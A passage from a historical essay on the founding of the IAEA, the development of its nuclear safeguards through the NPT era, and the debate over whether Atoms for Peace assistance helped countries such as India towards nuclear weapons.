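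The second change let the Conference make real decisions, but only when the Board asked it to. The Board might find this useful when deadlocked but could ignore it when united. The third change was the firmest gain, since the Board could no longer appoint the Director General alone. The drafting states could accept all three changes because only the third took a decision away from the Board against its will. Poland's failed proposal would have allowed that on every matter.

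The newcomers also made some practical improvements. All 20 Latin American countries sponsored a clause, adopted by 57 votes to none, that lets the agency help members find outside money for projects without guaranteeing the loans. The Soviet Union tried to remove the agency's power to borrow and lost by 49 votes to 9. It then proposed funding the agency's own plants and materials only from voluntary contributions, and lost by 52 to 10. The developing countries had voted with Moscow on safeguards and sovereignty, but they wanted reactors, and a small, cheap agency would have been of little use to them.

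### China and South Africa

Article IV limited founding membership to members of the UN and its specialised agencies, the same rule that governed invitations. The Nationalist government on Taiwan held China's seat in the UN, so the rule kept out the communist government in Beijing without naming it. At the Washington meeting, the Soviet Union had proposed Beijing for a place on the Board and lost by nine votes to three. When the twelve invited 87 states, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India insisted on a footnote. According to Press' *Atomic Energy Control* (1956), a New Zealand newspaper report, the footnote would explain their reservations about inviting the governments of Nationalist China, South Korea and Vietnam.

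Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, lists "China", meaning the government on Taiwan, among the first 70 signatories. Britain recognised the government in Beijing and formally reserved its position on whether Taiwan's signature was valid. Beijing could in theory have applied later, but it would have needed a recommendation from the agency's Board, which had a pro-Western majority. Beijing tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and did not join the agency until 1984.

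South Africa, by contrast, had a strong claim to a seat on the Board. It produced large amounts of uranium as a by-product of gold mining, had helped to draft the Statute from the start, and counted as the most advanced country in Africa and the Middle East. The criteria in Article VI cover only atomic technology and uranium, so apartheid was no obstacle. South Africa held the seat for a region in which most other governments opposed its racial policies, and its presence on the Board was one reason African and Arab delegations wanted more seats. It remained on the Board until 1977, when the other members chose Egypt instead.

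The agency thus excluded Beijing, the government of the world's most populous country, for political reasons, and gave South Africa a seat on technical grounds. Both decisions served the Western states that had begun the drafting. They also helped make agreement possible, because the United States still considered South African uranium important and would not have joined a body that admitted Beijing.

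### How the Statute came into force

The Statute required 18 ratifications, including three from the five leading nuclear powers, so no single power could block it. The four Western countries in that group could start the agency without the Soviet Union, which needed at least two of them to do the same.

Ratification dates recorded by the United Nations show that the second condition delayed the agency's start. Guatemala ratified first, on 29 March 1957, and the Soviet Union followed on 8 April, sixteen weeks before the United States. By 16 July, 19 states had ratified, enough to meet the first condition, but the Soviet Union was still the only one of the five. Without the second condition, the agency would have begun that day with one nuclear power as a member. On 29 July the other four deposited their ratifications, along with Australia and Brazil, bringing the total to 26.

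In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the Statute to be approved either by an ordinary vote of both houses of Congress or as a treaty with the Senate's consent. Eisenhower chose the Senate, which consented in June 1957. He also planned to ask Congress for authority to transfer nuclear material, because the Act's procedure was cumbersome. Each agreement with the agency would have to lie before Congress for 30 days and would need the president's written finding that it posed no unreasonable risk.

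Congress was wary of an agency in which the Soviet Union had a say. Fischer writes that many in Congress preferred that the United States supply uranium directly to friendly countries, so that it could choose the recipients and keep the uranium away from the Soviet Union and its allies. The Senate's formal conditions, however, concerned amendments to the Statute. Under Article XVIII, an amendment binds every member state once two thirds of them have accepted it, so other countries could change the agency's powers without American agreement. The Senate required the government to submit every amendment to it. If the member states adopted an amendment that the Senate had voted down, the United States would leave the agency.

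The Statute allowed any member to withdraw over an amendment it disliked. The Senate declared in advance that the United States would have to withdraw if the Senate rejected an amendment that was adopted. Since the agency depended on the United States for most of its promised fuel, other members had good reason to avoid amendments that the Senate might reject. India ratified with its observations on inequality, and neutral Switzerland ratified with a reservation about the agency's dealings with the Security Council.

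### The Preparatory Commission and the choice of Vienna

The Statute's annex took effect on the first day of signature, nine months before the rest of the treaty. This allowed the Preparatory Commission, made up of the twelve drafting states and six elected ones, to start work while parliaments were still debating. The commission could borrow money from the UN, and the agency would repay it. Under the April draft, the commission would only have arranged the first General Conference and chosen the designated members of the first Board. The Statute conference added work on the budget, staff, headquarters and a draft agreement with the UN.

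The delegates tentatively chose Vienna as the agency's headquarters on 23 October 1956, the day they approved the Statute, and the first General Conference confirmed the choice a year later. The obvious explanation is that Austria lay between the two blocs and had declared itself neutral in 1955, after the occupying powers agreed to leave. But there is little evidence of how governments reached the decision. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*, the website of a research project on the agency's history, says historians have not sufficiently examined why the city was chosen or who supported it.

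Vienna was convenient for diplomats but poorly suited to hold Eisenhower's uranium bank. Article IX requires the agency to protect its fissile material against seizure and to avoid storing too much of it in one country or region. Bechhoefer and Stein thought a remote island might work, since guards there could dump the material into the sea in an emergency.

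## The agency's first fifteen years: from a weak body to inspections

When the first General Conference closed in October 1957, the agency had 59 members but very little work. In *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for it, starting with reducing American and Soviet stocks of fissile material. He writes that by 1957 "not one of the four was in early prospect".

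The governments that had agreed on the Statute soon disagreed about how to run the agency. The United States insisted on an American Director General, the congressman Sterling Cole, despite an informal plan to choose a neutral scientist. The Board met 84 times in its first nine months, and Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts 25 meetings on whether to hire any safeguards staff. In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed doing without a safeguards division for the time being, but the proposal lost by 17 votes to 6.

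### What became of the uranium bank

The bank started with ample pledges. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had pledged just over 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, and Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Ceylon had offered unenriched material. Fischer reports that, with some "minute exceptions", none of it ever went to Vienna. The agency never built a store or hired guards for it.

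The deals the agency did arrange were tiny compared with the amount pledged. In 1959 it sold Japan about three tonnes of natural uranium, which contained some 21 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.4% of the pledge. Some years later, according to the IAEA, the United States leased it about 2,530 kilograms of natural uranium for Mexico. The fuel was for a sub-critical assembly, a research device that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

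Countries that wanted reactors found it simpler, quicker and no more expensive to deal directly with a supplier. Nuclear power grew more slowly than expected, so there was no fuel shortage for an agency to relieve. The United States also preferred bilateral agreements, which let it choose its partners. Cole complained that his own government was undercutting one of the agency's chief functions.

Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought American power reactors through the agency, probably because they did not want to be seen buying from a superpower. Fischer calls the arrangement a legal fiction. When a 1978 American law required stricter terms, Yugoslavia asked the agency to help it resist, but the agency could do nothing because the reactor and fuel actually came from the United States.

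The failure of the bank also weakened inspection, because an agency that supplied almost nothing had almost nothing to inspect unless governments invited it.

### Why Euratom inspected itself

Outside North America and the Soviet Union, only Western Europe was planning to use nuclear power on a large scale. In March 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, with its own safeguards. A year later Euratom and the United States negotiated a joint programme to build 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power capacity by the end of 1963. The United States would supply enriched fuel, and Euratom would check that nobody diverted it.

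Cole sent angry telegrams to Strauss and Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the Board, warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". At a hurried meeting in June 1958, Strauss took Cole's side. He feared that other regions would set up their own atomic organisations to escape international inspection.

Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead anyway. Euratom already had a working system, while the IAEA had none, and Euratom agreed to follow principles based on Article XII of the Statute. But the Americans mainly wanted to tie West Germany into a stable Western Europe and end its old enmity with France, and they thought building up European institutions would help.

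The agreement came into force in February 1959 and kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. Fischer thinks its worst effect was on the Soviet Union, which distrusted West Germany more than any other country. In his view, the Soviet Union had no reason to help develop IAEA safeguards once it could no longer learn about West German plants from them. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the Soviet delegate had already sided with India against inspection in 1956, before Euratom existed.

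### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

Japan gave the agency its first inspection work. In 1958 Japan asked for uranium for JRR-3, a ten-megawatt research reactor at Tokai, and Canada offered to supply it free. The two governments hoped that a real case would break the deadlock in the Board. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

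The agency printed the contracts of 24 March 1959 in *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1959). Japan paid the agency $35.50 a kilogram for between 3,000 and 3,200 kilograms of uranium, or at most $113,600. Ownership passed from Canada to the agency and from the agency to Japan, but Japan collected the uranium in Canada, so the agency never had to store it.

The conditions were strict for such a small sale. Japan promised not to use the uranium, or any plutonium made from it, for any military purpose, and not to send either abroad without the agency's written consent. The Board would settle the details of inspection after consulting Japan. If the two sides disagreed, the Board could make Japan comply at once while arbitrators considered the dispute.

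Although the reactor was small, in 300 days at full power it could make up to about three kilograms of plutonium, half the amount in the Nagasaki bomb.

The sale also showed that the Board could not keep arguing out a new set of safeguards for every transfer, because even minor agreements would take months. A group of governors asked for general rules, and the staff produced a first draft in May 1959.

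### How the rules grew

The agency published its safeguards rules as information circulars, and people still refer to them by their circular numbers.

| Document | What it covered | What triggered safeguards | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 (January 1961) | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat and small research facilities | Supply by the agency, or a request from the states concerned | India and the Soviet Union; France gave lukewarm support |
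| INFCIRC/26/Add.1 (February 1964) | Reactors of any size | The same | Four members in the General Conference |
| INFCIRC/66 (September 1965) | Reactors; reprocessing plants from 1966; conversion and fuel fabrication plants from 1968 | An agency project, a request from the parties to a bilateral agreement, or a state's own request | Nobody in the final vote |
| INFCIRC/153 (1971) | All nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities | Joining the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons | West Germany, Japan and others resisted wide access for inspectors |

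The Board took 20 months to turn the first draft into the rules in INFCIRC/26. In 1960 it sent the General Conference a text without making clear whether it wanted approval or only comments, and the Conference voted 43 to 19 merely to take note of it.

The agency's rules, published as *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), left a good deal out. They did not apply to mines or ore-processing plants, and they exempted reactors below three megawatts. Natural uranium from the agency came under safeguards only if the country had more than ten tonnes of it for declared peaceful use, counting other suppliers' deliveries that the agency had been told about. Under these rules, the sale to Japan would have needed no safeguards if Japan had held less than another seven tonnes. For plutonium the limit was 200 grams, and a country with less than a kilogram had to send only one routine report a year.

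Above those limits, the agency approved the design of each plant and agreed with the government on what records to keep. The government sent regular reports and had 48 hours to report any unusual loss. Inspectors then audited these records and measured the material.

A separate document of June 1961 dealt with the inspectors. The Statute gave them access at all times, but the new rules required the agency to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection and to name the inspectors. A government could reject individual inspectors, choose their routes and send officials with them. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced laboratories, especially when the leading nuclear powers were exempt. The first inspection, in 1962, was at a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power. The United States also offered four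 of its reactors for practice, including a power station at Piqua, Ohio.

By 1963 Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan. All were too big to be covered by the agency's 1961 rules. India did not object to extending the rules, perhaps because it wanted the reactors. *The Agency's Safeguards* (INFCIRC/26/Add.1, 1964) extended them and let inspectors into the largest plants at any time. The agency no longer had to count routine visits to a plant if the formula gave more than twelve a year.

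The extension also covered borrowed, safeguarded fuel that a country put into its own unsafeguarded reactor. Suppose this fuel supplied 20% of the reactor's fissile atoms. Under the 1961 rules, the plutonium produced was exempt from safeguards unless the borrowed fuel more than doubled the reactor's power. Under the extension, safeguards on large reactors covered a matching 20% of the plutonium, and all of it once the borrowed share passed 30%.

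One critic called the 1961 safeguards rules among "the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history", and in 1964 the Board asked a working group under Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian physicist, to rewrite them. The group finished within a year. Under the new rules, INFCIRC/66, safeguards applied to nuclear material as it moved from plant to plant. If safeguarded uranium produced plutonium in a reactor, the plutonium was under safeguards too, and so was anything later produced with it.

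The text also reassured governments. According to *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), which includes the later additions, the agency had to protect a country's commercial secrets and avoid hampering its development. Only the Board could ask a government to stop building or running a plant.

But a country could still have one plant under INFCIRC/66 safeguards and another that the agency did not inspect. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor outside IAEA safeguards.

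### Why the great powers changed their minds

In 1961 Soviet officials described safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had woven to hold back developing countries. That year the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out of the General Conference when it approved Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist with Western backing, as Cole's successor. But in June 1963 Emelyanov voted to extend safeguards to large reactors, and told a startled Board that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task.

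The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the explanation that best fits the timing of the change. After coming close to nuclear war, the two superpowers began looking for things they could agree on. Goldschmidt, then the French governor, thought this was the main reason. In February 1963, no member of the Board voted against the plan to cover large reactors, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests.

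China may also have influenced the Soviet vote. The Soviet Union had trained Chinese weapons scientists, and Khrushchev later wrote that a prototype bomb was packed for shipment before Moscow cancelled the delivery. By 1963 the two countries were hostile, and Soviet leaders had learned that giving another country nuclear help could endanger their own. China's first test in October 1964 came too late to explain the vote, but it made a wider treaty seem more urgent. France had tested a bomb in 1960, and Kennedy had spoken of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s.

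Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause of Moscow's change of mind in 1963 was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. This fear explains why Moscow would want strong safeguards, but not the timing, because it predated 1963 and IAEA inspectors had no prospect of entering West Germany soon. The missile crisis probably made it easier for Soviet leaders to act on an interest they already had.

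American policy changed at about the same time. Soon after Kennedy took office, an advisory committee under the physicist Henry Smyth recommended that countries receiving American nuclear help accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Most of the bilateral agreements had allowed for this from the start, but the agency had lacked rules to apply. Every partner except Japan objected strongly. The partners knew the American inspectors and got on with them, while the agency might send somebody from an unfriendly country. But many of the agreements were coming up for amendment, and the partners still needed American fuel, so Washington had enough leverage to make them accept the change.

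Japan was the first country to transfer its American-supplied plants to agency safeguards, in September 1963. They included two large reactors and eleven smaller reactors and research assemblies. Britain followed the American policy, though neither Britain nor the United States applied it to Euratom. The agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors in June 1964, and with 32 states covering 78 reactors and four other plants by June 1970. Its safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970.

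These agreements gave the agency the steady work that the uranium bank had failed to provide. The material still came from the United States, Canada or Britain, and the agency only had to check how the recipient used it.

### What the NPT added

Ireland had been calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union both presented drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, but they soon disagreed about Euratom. The American draft would have accepted IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards. The Soviet Union objected that this would let a group of NATO members inspect themselves. The final treaty required every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but it allowed the Euratom states to negotiate their agreement with the agency together.

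Countries without nuclear weapons wanted a commitment from the nuclear powers to end the arms race, and assurances that the treaty would not cut them off from nuclear trade or technology. Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members complained in 1967 that only states without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards, as the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* records. To reduce the inequality, the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to inspection, though the agency has only ever had the money to inspect a few of them.

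The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It filled several gaps in the agency's Statute. Parties without nuclear weapons could no longer choose which plants to submit to inspection. The first of these parties had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement with the agency and another 18 months to conclude it.

The NPT also gave inspectors a clearer promise to check. The Statute had ruled out only military use of the agency's help. The NPT prohibited states without nuclear weapons from acquiring any nuclear explosive, including one meant for digging canals or mines. It was more permissive in one respect, because it allowed a state to withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine.

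The treaty also barred its members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA would safeguard the material there. American officials had worried since 1955 that suppliers would win customers by demanding weaker safeguards, and this rule made that harder for suppliers in the treaty.

The NPT did not give the agency any new way to punish violations.

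### The model agreement of 1971

The agency now needed a standard agreement quickly. The Board set up a committee open to all members, and 48 took part. The committee worked from June 1970 to March 1971, mostly under Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist. His appointment had worried some NATO governments, but he proved an excellent chairman.

The United States and the Soviet Union now both wanted strict inspection of other countries. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states wanted to protect their nuclear industries from disruption and spying. Under the resulting text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a government accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. But on routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in plants that the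 government has declared. Japan wanted inspectors only to check that its own control system worked, but the superpowers insisted that they also take independent measurements.

The method resembles a stocktaking. The agency divides a country's nuclear industry into areas and balances the material in each one:

*unaccounted for = (opening stock + deliveries in) − (shipments out + measured closing stock)*

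If a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or a measurement may be wrong.

This is hardest at reprocessing plants, where the material is in liquid form. In 1967 the agency sent ten inspectors to a plant at West Valley, New York, to practise on ten tonnes of used reactor fuel, and they accounted for all but 0.3% of the material. That was a good result for a trial, but at a plant that separates 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be six kilograms, enough for a bomb.

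By June 1971 the agency was negotiating 29 agreements. The most difficult talks were with the five Euratom states without nuclear weapons, which wanted Euratom to do the inspecting and the IAEA only to make spot checks. The agency refused, and under the agreement of April 1973 both organisations inspect, with Euratom's staff spending more days at each plant. Japan had insisted on equal treatment and got nearly the same terms. Both agreements came into force in 1977, almost twenty years after Cole's protest. Fischer, who worked for the agency at the time, admits that the agency defended these special terms on technical grounds when their real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify the NPT.

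After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under a full NPT safeguards agreement. Routine inspections under the 1971 model were meant to check declared material, and Iraq had not declared the programme. The Board could call for a special inspection elsewhere, but somebody first had to suspect a particular place. The IAEA concluded from Iraq, and then from North Korea, that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. Its existing agreements allowed some of this, but it needed new legal authority for the rest. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states report much more about their nuclear work, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Each state decides whether to sign.

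### Did a weak agency have to come first?

Governments could not have created a strong agency in 1956. The Baruch Plan had failed, India and the Soviet Union were resisting even limited inspection, and the great powers would not accept inspectors themselves. If governments had held out for a stronger agency, there would probably have been none when the NPT's negotiators needed one. The negotiators would then have had to create an inspectorate as well as a treaty, and getting from Eisenhower's speech to a Statute in force had taken more than three and a half years. Instead, the committee of 1970 could start from the 1965 rules, which the agency's inspectors had already tried out.

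The early steps may also have made inspection seem less alarming, since each went only a little further than the last. Governments that had worried in 1961 about letting a foreigner into one laboratory agreed in the 1970s to open their whole civilian nuclear industry to inspection. But fear of new nuclear powers had also grown, and it is hard to tell how much of the change came from that fear and how much from getting used to inspections.

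Euratom is the best evidence against this, since it had binding safeguards from the beginning. But it had only six members, all close neighbours that were already integrating their economies, whereas the IAEA had to satisfy both sides in the Cold War.

Perhaps the superpowers could also have created a new inspectorate in 1968, staffed by people who had worked under the American bilateral agreements. Governments do not always give new tasks to an existing body. In 1996 they agreed on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests and set up a separate organisation to verify it, although the IAEA had been inspecting for more than thirty years. A late start might have avoided some bad precedents, such as the advance notice and the restrictions on inspectors' movements that the Board accepted in 1961.

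Having an agency in place made NPT inspections quicker to organise and probably easier to accept, but the history doesn't show that the agency was necessary. Little that it did before 1963 seems to have changed Soviet or American policy. Without the missile crisis and the fear of a German bomb, it might well have continued to meet only a few low-priority needs of developing countries, as some observers saw it doing in 1961.

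## Did Atoms for Peace help countries towards the bomb?

While the IAEA's Board argued over its first inspection rules, the agency's leading members were already giving other countries reactors, training and scientific papers. Critics charge that this aid spread the means to make weapons faster than the agency could monitor them. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called nuclear energy programmes the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". The political scientist Nicholas Miller quotes him as an example of the conventional view, and disputes that view, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

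On that view, a civil programme helps a government that wants weapons. It trains physicists and engineers, its reactors make plutonium, and it gives the government an innocent reason to buy enrichment or reprocessing equipment. The officials who run it may also push for a weapons project to gain money and prestige.

### How much the suppliers shared

The United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, before the IAEA had inspected any reactors. American inspectors did much of that work in the meantime, but they could not keep track of what foreign students had learned in Chicago or what governments had published at Geneva.

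The United States paid up to $350,000 towards each research reactor. It eventually exported about 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to some 30 countries, mostly as fuel for such reactors. Between 1955 and 1974, more than 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear sites. Other countries were suppliers too. In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) counts more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Many of these led to little, and Miller notes that more than twenty countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

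Brazil, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all had American research reactors by 1967. All seven are also on Miller's list of 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons at some point between 1954 and 2009. But Colombia, Denmark, Greece and Portugal also had American research reactors and never sought a bomb.

### India's reactor and its promise

India is the clearest evidence that Atoms for Peace helped countries towards the bomb. In 1955 Canada offered India a large research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme. The United States sold India about 19 tonnes of heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, and the project became known as CIRUS, for "Canada-India Reactor, United States". India promised both suppliers that it would use what they provided only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to inspect.

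India signed the heavy water contract in March 1956, during the Washington meeting on the IAEA's Statute, and the reactor agreement on 28 April, ten days after the meeting ended. Indian diplomats were opposing safeguards in the draft Statute while their government was getting a reactor without any. Canadian officials had wanted more control over the used fuel but settled for the promise. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the Canadians had reason to think that India would find another supplier if they insisted.

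CIRUS started up in 1960. India soon made its own fuel for the reactor, which freed it from any conditions a foreign fuel supplier might set. By the mid-1960s India also had a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, a process that scientists had discussed openly at Geneva in 1955.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise of peaceful use. The agreements of 1956 did not define "peaceful", and the United States and the Soviet Union had experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining. India had not signed the NPT, which would have ruled out any such device. But the United States had told India in 1970, and Canada in 1971, that they would regard an explosion as a breach, so both sides knew before the test that they might read the promise differently.

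Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it in 1976. The American response was milder at first, but it led to much stricter rules for other countries. According to the NTI, a research organisation in Washington, the test prompted American-led efforts to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, in which exporting countries agree on common conditions. It also helped to bring about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including those they had built themselves, before buying nuclear supplies from the United States. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, more than thirty years after CIRUS started up.

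Inspectors could not have physically stopped India from using the plutonium, but they could have tracked it. India would then have had to cheat or openly break an agreement, whereas in fact it only had to interpret a vague word in its own favour.

### What the statistical studies found

One case cannot show whether nuclear help usually leads to weapons, so several researchers have compared large numbers of countries. Fuhrmann's study covers the widest range of help. Using his 2,000 agreements, he finds that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He reports this even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He supports his findings with short histories of India and Pakistan.

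In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studies a much narrower category that he calls "sensitive" assistance: helping a country make nuclear weapons, supplying it with large amounts of weapons-grade material, or helping it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1958 and 1997. Kroenig uses data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and allows for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. He estimates that sensitive assistance multiplied a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by about eight.

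The raw numbers show the same pattern. Three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, or 25%, compared with six of the other 144 countries, or about 4%. But three is a small number of cases. Kroenig's result remains statistically significant when he removes any one of these countries from the data, but not when he removes any two, which means that chance could then easily explain it.

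The suppliers on Kroenig's list are the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States. Several were deliberately arming a friendly country. France, for example, built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant and let Israeli observers attend its weapons tests. This kind of help had little to do with Atoms for Peace. When Kroenig tested ordinary help with building research or power reactors, he found that countries receiving it were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that some governments may have given up the option of a bomb in return for reactor help, as the NPT intended.

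That finding is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Kroenig asked whether a country had ever had foreign help building a reactor. Kroenig was among the four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in print (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010), so the disagreement is open.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) study the IAEA's own technical assistance, which is more widely available than any single country's. They link weapons programmes to one part of it, help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel). Their result gives no reason to suspect the agency's work on cancer treatment or farming. But it is still awkward for the agency, because its inspectors are supposed to catch misuse of the same skills that its assistance programme teaches.

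Miller asks a different question, whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek weapons. He counts a country as having a power programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction. By that measure, 28 countries had programmes and never pursued a bomb. Only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began a power programme before a weapons programme, and only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began.

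Miller calculates that between 1954 and 2000, a country with a nuclear power programme had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for a country without one. But countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, and when Miller allows for wealth and industry, the remaining difference is small enough to be chance. In seven of his nine statistical models, power programmes are associated with a slightly lower risk.

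Miller's numbers are also small. His percentages correspond to four weapons programmes begun in 780 "country-years" (one country in one year) with a nuclear power programme, and eleven in 5,418 without one. One of the four is Iran, whose reactor project had already stopped when its weapons work began. Miller admits that with so few cases his tests could miss a real effect. The tests are still evidence against a large effect.

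| Study | Kind of help or activity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of all kinds, 1950–2000 | More weapons programmes and more success, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance, 1945–2000 | Risk of acquiring weapons about eight times as high |
| Kroenig | Foreign help with building any reactor | No increase, and possibly a decrease |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA assistance with the fuel cycle | More weapons programmes |
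| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction, 1954–2000 | No clear effect |

Miller leaves out research reactors, so his result does not rule out that Atoms for Peace helped countries towards the bomb. In its first decade the programme consisted mainly of research reactors and training, and CIRUS was a research reactor. Miller accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA assistance may raise the risk of proliferation. He thinks power programmes do not, because they attract more attention from foreign intelligence agencies and leave a country with more to lose.

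### Who asks for help, and who gets it

All these studies face a selection problem. Governments that want weapons may seek more nuclear help than others, so they would make up a large share of the recipients even if the help made no difference.

Suppose there are 100 countries, of which 20 face a dangerous neighbour. Half of the threatened countries and one in twenty of the others will start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. The threatened countries are also more eager to sign nuclear agreements.

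| | With agreements | Of these, start a weapons programme | Without agreements | Of these, start a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Not threatened | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 56 | 10 (18%) | 44 | 4 (9%) |

Here the countries with agreements are twice as likely to start a weapons programme, although the agreements have no effect. The difference disappears when threatened countries are compared only with other threatened countries, since half of them start programmes with or without an agreement. Kroenig tried something similar by matching country-years with sensitive assistance to country-years without it that were alike in wealth, rivalries and so on. The estimated effect became larger, an increase in risk of more than 1,200%.

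But researchers can only match countries on what they can measure, and they can't measure a government's secret intentions. Some governments wanted weapons before they started nuclear energy programmes. Sweden began its programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, and Taiwan and South Korea started power programmes in the 1970s, shortly after they had started weapons programmes.

Suppliers also choose which countries to help. Fuhrmann's research on exporters, beginning with *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, suggests that they share civilian technology mainly for strategic reasons. If they favour friends who face a common enemy, they will often be helping the countries with the strongest motives to build a bomb, and studies will exaggerate the effect of the help. If they turn away countries they suspect, as the Soviet Union and China turned away Egypt in the 1960s,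 studies could understate the effect. Miller finds little sign that suppliers systematically refused power reactors to risky countries.

### Would the knowledge have spread anyway?

Defenders of Atoms for Peace argue that refusing to share would only have delayed the spread of nuclear technology, and that sharing at least brought inspectors in. The first claim is partly right. By 1955 the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and France could all teach other countries about reactors. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who found that a country with fairly modest skills could develop enrichment centrifuges by itself, and that most countries that did so went undetected. North Korea built a reactor in secret and did not formally tell the IAEA about it until 1992.

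Critics also tend to blame civilian sharing for what other suppliers did later. According to a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, sharing technology with Iran and North Korea laid the foundation for today's worries about both. The United States gave Iran training and its first research reactor. But according to Kroenig, Iran got its help with enrichment and reprocessing from China and Pakistan in the 1980s and 1990s, and North Korea also got its enrichment help from Pakistan.

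Jacques Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often have held back developing countries' capacity to make weapons. His argument is a reason for caution about studies that treat each new agreement as a step towards a bomb.

Still, published knowledge was not enough to produce a working programme. Iraq spent billions of dollars and failed with one enrichment method after another in the 1980s. Egypt received no sensitive help until France assisted it with reprocessing in 1980, and it made little progress. Israel, by contrast, had only a small research reactor in 1958 and assembled its first weapon in 1967, after years of French help. India eventually built a bigger research reactor of its own, but it started up only in 1985, 25 years after CIRUS. India might have moved faster if it had needed to, but Canada and the United States very probably saved it years. That mattered because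 a later programme would have had to deal with the NPT and more cautious suppliers.

### What the suppliers got in return

The second half of the defence, that countries accepted inspections in return for assistance, holds for much of the American programme. Before the NPT, no country had to admit inspectors unless it had agreed to, and countries usually agreed because they wanted a reactor or fuel. If the United States had refused to supply anyone, it would have had no inspectors in Japan or anywhere else, and no agreements to transfer to the IAEA in the 1960s. But the inspections covered only what the supplier had provided.

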